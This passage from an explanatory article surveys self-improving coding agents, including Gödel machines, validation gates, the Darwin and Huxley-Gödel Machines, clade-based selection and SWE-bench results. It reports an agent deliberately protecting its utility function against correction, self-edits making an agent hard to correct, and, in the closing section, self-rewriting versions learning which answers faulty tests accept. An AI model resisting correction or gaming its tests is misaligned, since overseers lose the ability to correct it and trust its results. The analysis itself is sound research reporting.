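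In the polynomial example, the capacity gate would stop the degree from rising beyond what 20 examples can support. The validation gate would reject most changes that merely fit the coin tosses. With both gates, true performance improves at every accepted step, and the final predictor has a standard statistical guarantee.

These results require every example to come independently from the same unchanging source. They also require the validation sample to be independent of the training sample. An agent that keeps choosing rewrites by their results on one validation sample will gradually fit itself to that sample too. The paper appeared under its present title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

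The two gates protect an agent's ability to learn facts, such as how often a predictor is right, but are much less useful for choosing between decision theories. A switch from CDT to LDT needn't change the agent's models of the world, so it could pass the capacity gate trivially. And a predictor that responds to the agent's code isn't an unchanging source of examples, because rewriting the agent can change the predictor's behavior.

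*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the tension to human oversight. Developers correct AI systems through feedback, which works only if the system can still learn from it. If self-edits increase the system's capacity without limit, a finite amount of correction may no longer carry over to new situations. An agent could therefore become hard to correct without deciding to resist, unlike the realistic agent, which protects its utility function on purpose.

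### Replacing proof with testing

Nobody has a practical way to prove that a large program will do better after a rewrite, so recent systems use tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The agent edits its own software, and the system then tests the modified version on a set of programming tasks.

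These systems rewrite the prompts, tools and control logic of coding agents. They do not change the language model or rewrite decision theories, and none of their tasks contains a predictor or a copy of the agent whose behaviour depends on the agent's choice. The systems are still relevant because they show what happens when a machine accepts rewrites based on evidence instead of proof.

Testing also applies a different standard, because a test only compares results, whereas a Gödel machine with causal axioms accepts a rewrite only if those axioms support it. In a test over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that examined each candidate procedure before filling the boxes, one-boxing procedures would score higher. The test would select them even if they replaced a causal procedure that would have two-boxed once the boxes were full. For early predictors, the result would depend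 on whether the test let them examine the candidate or only its ancestor.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of versions, arranged as a family tree, so it doesn't have to replace each version with a better one. It repeatedly picks a version to modify, favouring those with higher scores, and immediately tests each new version on several tasks. At the end of the run, it returns the version with the best results.

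This assumes that a version that is good at programming will also be good at producing better versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find that it often isn't. The descendants of a lower-scoring version may do much better than those of a high-scoring one. A Gödel machine would take this into account, because it judges a rewrite by all its expected consequences, including later rewrites.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. To decide which version to modify next, it estimates the promise of a version a as

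passes in a's clade / (passes in a's clade + failures in a's clade).

Suppose version A has passed 12 of 20 tests, and its descendants have passed 18 of 60. Version B has passed 8 of 20, and its descendants have passed 36 of 60. A has the higher score on its own tests, 60% to 40%, but B's clade, which includes B and its descendants, leads A's by 55% to 37.5%. The machine doesn't always pick the version with the higher clade score. It adds some randomness, especially early on, to also try versions with little evidence behind them.

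It also modifies and tests versions in separate steps, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions, which allows about 55 versions for 800 tests. When the budget runs out, it selects the final version based on each version's own test results.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a machine that knew the true promise of every clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. Their proof assumes a much simpler setting than Schmidhuber's, in which only the final agent's performance counts, tests are repeatable, and each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. The real machine can only estimate that promise from past tests, so it has no guarantee that any particular rewrite is an improvement.

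### What the coding agents achieved

Wang, Piękos and their co-authors compared the two machines with a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. They used 60 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and the programming exercises in the Polyglot benchmark. Each system started with the same agent and was limited to 800 tests.

On the 60 tasks, the correlation between a version's own score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The clade estimate's correlation was 0.78, calculated without the test results most closely tied to the best descendant. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weights, the clade estimate's correlation falls to 0.51, not far above the others.

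| System | Score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Score on Polyglot | Processor hours on SWE-bench Verified | Processor hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% | Did not finish | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

All three systems improved on the starting agent. The differences between them are less certain, since 53.3% and 56.7% of 60 tasks differ by only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lower use of processor time is more striking, though some of the reduction comes from running many tests and modifications at once.

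In a longer run on all 500 tasks, with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. To check that the final agent hadn't merely fitted itself to those tasks, Wang, Piękos and their co-authors tried it on 207 new tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1%, while its original ancestor solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, used the same language model and solved 39.6%, one task fewer. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but "human-level" here means about equal to one good human-designed system.

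### Doubts about the test

An agent that accepts rewrites based on test results is only as reliable as the tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues warn that both human and machine designs may overfit SWE-bench Verified. Some of its problems may have been in language models' training data, so they also tested their agent on part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. It solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

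The doubts grew in February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified concluding that it no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the auditors found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

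The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent also did better on other benchmarks, so the audit doesn't show that its gains were illusory. But faulty tests do more harm when a machine uses them to rewrite itself than when someone uses them to compare finished products. A faulty test can reject a version that solves the problem correctly and favour one that has learned which answers the test accepts, and the favoured version then writes the next one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.
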